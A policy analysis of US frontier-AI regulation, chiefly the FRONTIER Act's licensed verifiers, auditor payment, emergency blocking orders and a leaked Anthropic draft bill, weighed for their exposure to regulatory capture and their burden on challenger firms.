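A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, so that they would lose nothing by being harsh. Assignment would also help a challenger that couldn't otherwise book a well-known evaluator. But an official could send a friendly evaluator to one company and a hostile one to its rival, so a random draw from a list of qualified evaluators would be safer. The draw might still pick an evaluator who knows little about the developer's kind of model. As a compromise, the developer could choose its evaluator but sign a fixed contract for several years, and dismiss the evaluator only for a reason the regulator accepts.

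Auditors' access matters as much as their payment. Under the Act, a developer can require compliance auditors to work on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. The IVOs that assess the very largest developers get stronger terms, because security restrictions on them must be narrowly tailored and they must describe in their reports any material limit on what they could see.

### Licensing the verifiers

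Licensing is meant to stop developers from hiring an evaluator that will approve anything. The Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would handle it in four steps:

1. An applicant submits a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, its staff's qualifications and how it will get developers to correct faults.
2. The Under Secretary grants a licence after finding that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
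3. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.
4. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence for any of several reasons, including obsolete methods, lost independence or a verified model that turns out to lack adequate safeguards. An IVO keeps its licence in the last case if it had identified the fault and the developer failed to fix it.

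Sending the report to both at once prevents a developer from suppressing bad findings by firing the IVO. But the bill has no rule on how developers pay IVOs, though it has one for compliance auditors. It leaves IVO payment to conflict-of-interest regulations that the Under Secretary would write. An IVO must be independent of an industry that pays its fees and has employed many of the people best able to do the work.

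The new office may also struggle to judge applicants. It would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, and the bill gives it no budget. It could collect fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. According to King, an earlier draft from the same sponsors would have given the existing testing centre, CAISI, a role in the scheme and $100 million a year. The office would be easier to capture if it had no experts of its own.

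The Act also limits lawsuits against IVOs. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only over wilful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury. This would help new verifiers enter the market, since few could insure themselves against a $10 billion claim. It would also remove one of the main penalties for careless work, so deterring such work would depend more on the threat of revocation.

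The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are and what keeps others out. These reports could reveal a shortage of verifiers before it held back challengers. Because the GAO works for Congress, a captured Commerce Department couldn't easily suppress the findings, but the GAO can only recommend changes.

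### Private regulators in competition

King traces the idea behind the IVO scheme to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under that proposal, government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that verifiers under such a system can improve their methods without waiting for a new law, while the government removes verifiers whose work fails in practice.

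Competition among verifiers should keep prices down and reward speed, both of which would help challengers. King points out that no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. But a developer may not want a strict one either, so the licence has to make verifiers rigorous.

Catastrophes are rare, so a verifier's safety record alone gives officials little basis for revoking its approval. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% under a strict verifier and 2% under a lax one, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years and the lax one has a 90% chance. Officials therefore have to check the verifier's work itself. The Act lets them order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but this requires money and expertise that the new office may not have.

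The market would also be very small. If five developers were large enough to need an IVO and four IVOs divided them among themselves, most IVOs would have a single client and would be in serious trouble if they lost it. The Act allows an IVO to subcontract parts of an assessment, so a specialist in biological risks, for example, could find work without assessing a whole company.

### Opt-in oversight and industry-run bodies

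Ball proposes a voluntary alternative to a central regulator. Government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Because companies could stay out, other professions would have less to capture.

Protection from lawsuits in return for certification is worth more to a rich company, which has more to lose. Suppose a developer faces a 0.1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment. The protection saves an incumbent that could pay the full amount an average of $10 million a year. A challenger with only $200 million to lose saves at most $200,000. If certification costs $1 million a year, only the incumbent joins. Customers might then treat the certificate as a mark of established firms, and the challenger's models would go unexamined. Public funding for small firms'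 certification could correct this.

Developers may also shop for the most lenient certifier. They would have less reason to do so if they lost their protection whenever their certifier lost its authorisation.

Another option is an industry-run body under public supervision. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rule changes and hears appeals. A similar body for AI would have ready access to expertise, and its members could fund it.

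But FINRA has thousands of member firms, and only a handful of companies lead frontier AI. If those companies wrote the tests and decided who could join, they would control entry much as Stigler described. A public agency would at least have to guarantee membership to any developer that met published standards, and people from outside the industry would need a majority on the board. Even then, the leading companies' engineers would probably write most of the first drafts of the tests.

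### Time limits on the power to block

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders combine fast action with automatic expiry:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to justify the order.
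3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which can't happen while a hearing request remains undecided.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

If officials miss their deadlines, the developer gets its model back. This protects companies from an indefinite hold, but a dangerous model could also return because an agency was slow. The time limits are still long for a challenger. The challenger in the earlier examples has $200 million in the bank. It would spend $123 million of that during a 45-day order and run out of money before a 90-day final order ended. During the first 45 days, courts could hear only constitutional objections. The Act also sets no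 limit on the number of renewals.

A recent case shows why the limits matter to companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an unprecedented use of export control law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who work at policy groups and are not allies of Anthropic on regulation, warn in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* that unexplained orders like this will make companies hold back new models.

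The Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to punish a disfavoured company or help a favoured one. An official could still give a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

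### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft covers much of the same ground as the FRONTIER Act, with some important differences (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*; Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

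| Feature | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | IVOs that the government licenses | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Payment | No payment by result for compliance auditors; IVO rules left to regulation | The developer may pay, but not by result |
| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
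| Weight of the officials' view | The court overturns a final order only if it is unreasonable or unlawful | The court decides every question "without deference" |
| Updating the standards | Officials can revise them | Officials can't set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| State laws | Displaces those on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reports | Displaces similar laws and also stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

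Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected that a court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm that refusing the order might do. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

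*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state law to make clearer that states should keep a role in setting evaluator standards. He defended court approval because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and compared the approval process to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. But he agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

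Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wants the government to take a dangerous model offline first and argue afterwards, since some AI disasters might be irreversible.

Cimino's answer is strongest on the level of harm that would justify blocking a model. The draft requires a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. He said Anthropic took this threshold from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. His answer is weaker on state laws. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that state rules should stay in place unless Congress matched or exceeded the rigour of Anthropic's own proposal, a condition the company can make easier to meet by weakening that proposal.

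The episode shows that an incumbent can influence a law very early, by supplying wording that busy congressional offices have asked for. Congress has not adopted the wording, so this isn't evidence of successful capture. The draft would weaken the rules for everyone, which is closer to corrosive capture than to entrenchment. Cheap audits and a high bar for blocking would help challengers too, especially those that couldn't survive a 45-day suspension. But the draft would also harm challengers indirectly, because buyers would learn little from an unlicensed evaluator's certificate and an unknown firm would therefore gain less from passing.

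Anthropic may have been thinking mainly of its own treatment in June when it wrote the draft. Hashim thinks the company wanted protection after being the target of a capricious government. That motive is understandable, but one company's bad experience with one official is a poor basis for rules that apply to every developer's models.

### Safeguards written under pressure

The hardest objection to the design reply is that lawmakers face the same pressures the safeguards are supposed to resist, so companies that can capture a regulator may also be able to persuade Congress to leave out the clauses that would prevent capture. Changing a few words can be enough, such as replacing "license" with "register".

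Public criticism improved the FRONTIER Act, which gives some reason for optimism. Its sponsors first published a draft of nearly 300 pages and asked for comments. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its limits on state law, and Bullock called the draft "net-negative as written". The sponsors narrowed those limits, and Bullock then described the new bill as by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. But in the same revision they also removed $100 million a year for CAISI, which was a defence against capture.

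Anthropic's draft attracted similar scrutiny only because someone leaked it. Congress could make such scrutiny routine by requiring members to publish any bill text they receive from a company the bill would regulate, though the same companies would probably oppose that rule too.

None of this fully answers the objection. But companies can lobby over a bill as well as lobby a regulator, and a bill is easier for opponents to follow, because its final text is public and they know when the vote will happen. A regulator makes hundreds of small decisions over many years, with few outsiders watching. It therefore makes sense for lawmakers to write the most important safeguards into the law itself, provided the law can still change as the technology does.

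### If officials do nothing

One way to identify the most reliable safeguards is to ask how well each would work if the responsible officials were captured or did nothing. The FRONTIER Act's safeguards vary a good deal on this test.

| Provision | Effect if officials do nothing |
|---|---|
| Published framework and yearly audit | Both duties begin a year after enactment anyway |
| Ban on paying compliance auditors by result | It applies anyway |
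| Yearly report on the verifier market | Congress's auditors write it anyway |
| Emergency order | It lapses, whether or not the danger has passed |
| IVO assessments | They never begin, because the duty starts only after officials license the first IVO |
| Revoking a lax verifier's licence | The verifier keeps working |
| Enforcement by states | States may be unable to take part, because they must opt in under federal rules |

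The first three depend least on a regulator's good will. State enforcement could also depend little on it, because the Act lets state attorneys general who opt in sue developers for up to $1 million a day. An incumbent would then have to win over many officials in both parties to avoid all enforcement. But the Under Secretary "may" write the rules for opting in, and is not required to. The US attorney general could also pause a state's case by suing over the same violations, and might then settle for very little.

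Congress could fix some of these weaknesses with default rules. For example, states could opt in by sending a letter. If no IVO had a licence after 18 months, the Act could require the largest developers to hire any evaluator that met criteria set out in the Act itself.

Automatic rules can also keep an obsolete test in force, the kind of rigidity critics of Anthropic's draft complained about. A safer design has fixed procedures, such as who pays, who sees the reports and when an order ends, but lets officials update the tests.

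### Three regimes compared

These choices combine into three broad kinds of law, ranging from a duty to publish to a review that can lead to a blocked release. The costs below come from the yearly budgets calculated earlier. The first two costs exclude any testing that a developer promises in its own framework.

| Regime | Burden on a developer | Openness to capture | Safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|
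| Publication only | $0.1 million to $1.1 million a year; no delay | Low, as officials decide little, but developers can write vague promises | Outsiders can criticise weak plans but can't check whether developers follow them |
| Compliance audit | $0.4 million to $2.1 million a year; no routine delay | Moderate, through the choice of auditor and the wording of the framework | Catches broken promises, but not weak ones |
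| Adequacy review with power to block | About $12 million a year, possibly several million more; 45 days or longer if officials suspend a model | High, through licences, standards and blocking decisions | Can catch weak plans and stop a dangerous model, if the reviewers are competent |

A compliance audit adds at most about $1 million a year to the cost of publishing a framework, and makes the promises in it more believable. It is the easiest step to defend on competitive grounds. Its value depends on what the framework must contain, so a company that wanted to weaken the audit would lobby over those requirements first.

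Under the FRONTIER Act, the cost of an adequacy review would hardly affect competition. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would need one, and its cost of $12.2 million a year would be at most 0.7% of their average annual revenue. The power to block models threatens challengers more because it applies to frontier developers of every size. Lawmakers could protect challengers by speeding up hearings for companies with little cash, without exempting their models.

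The adequacy review is also the regime that companies have most reason to capture. The Act limits the damage by keeping the other two regimes in place, so if the IVOs became lax, the largest developers would still have to publish their frameworks and pass a yearly audit.

That protection would disappear if Congress required only publication, the weakest regime, and still displaced state law. Such a law would reduce burden and capture risk on paper, but it would override the yearly audits planned in Illinois and leave frontier models with less outside checking than they would have with no federal law.
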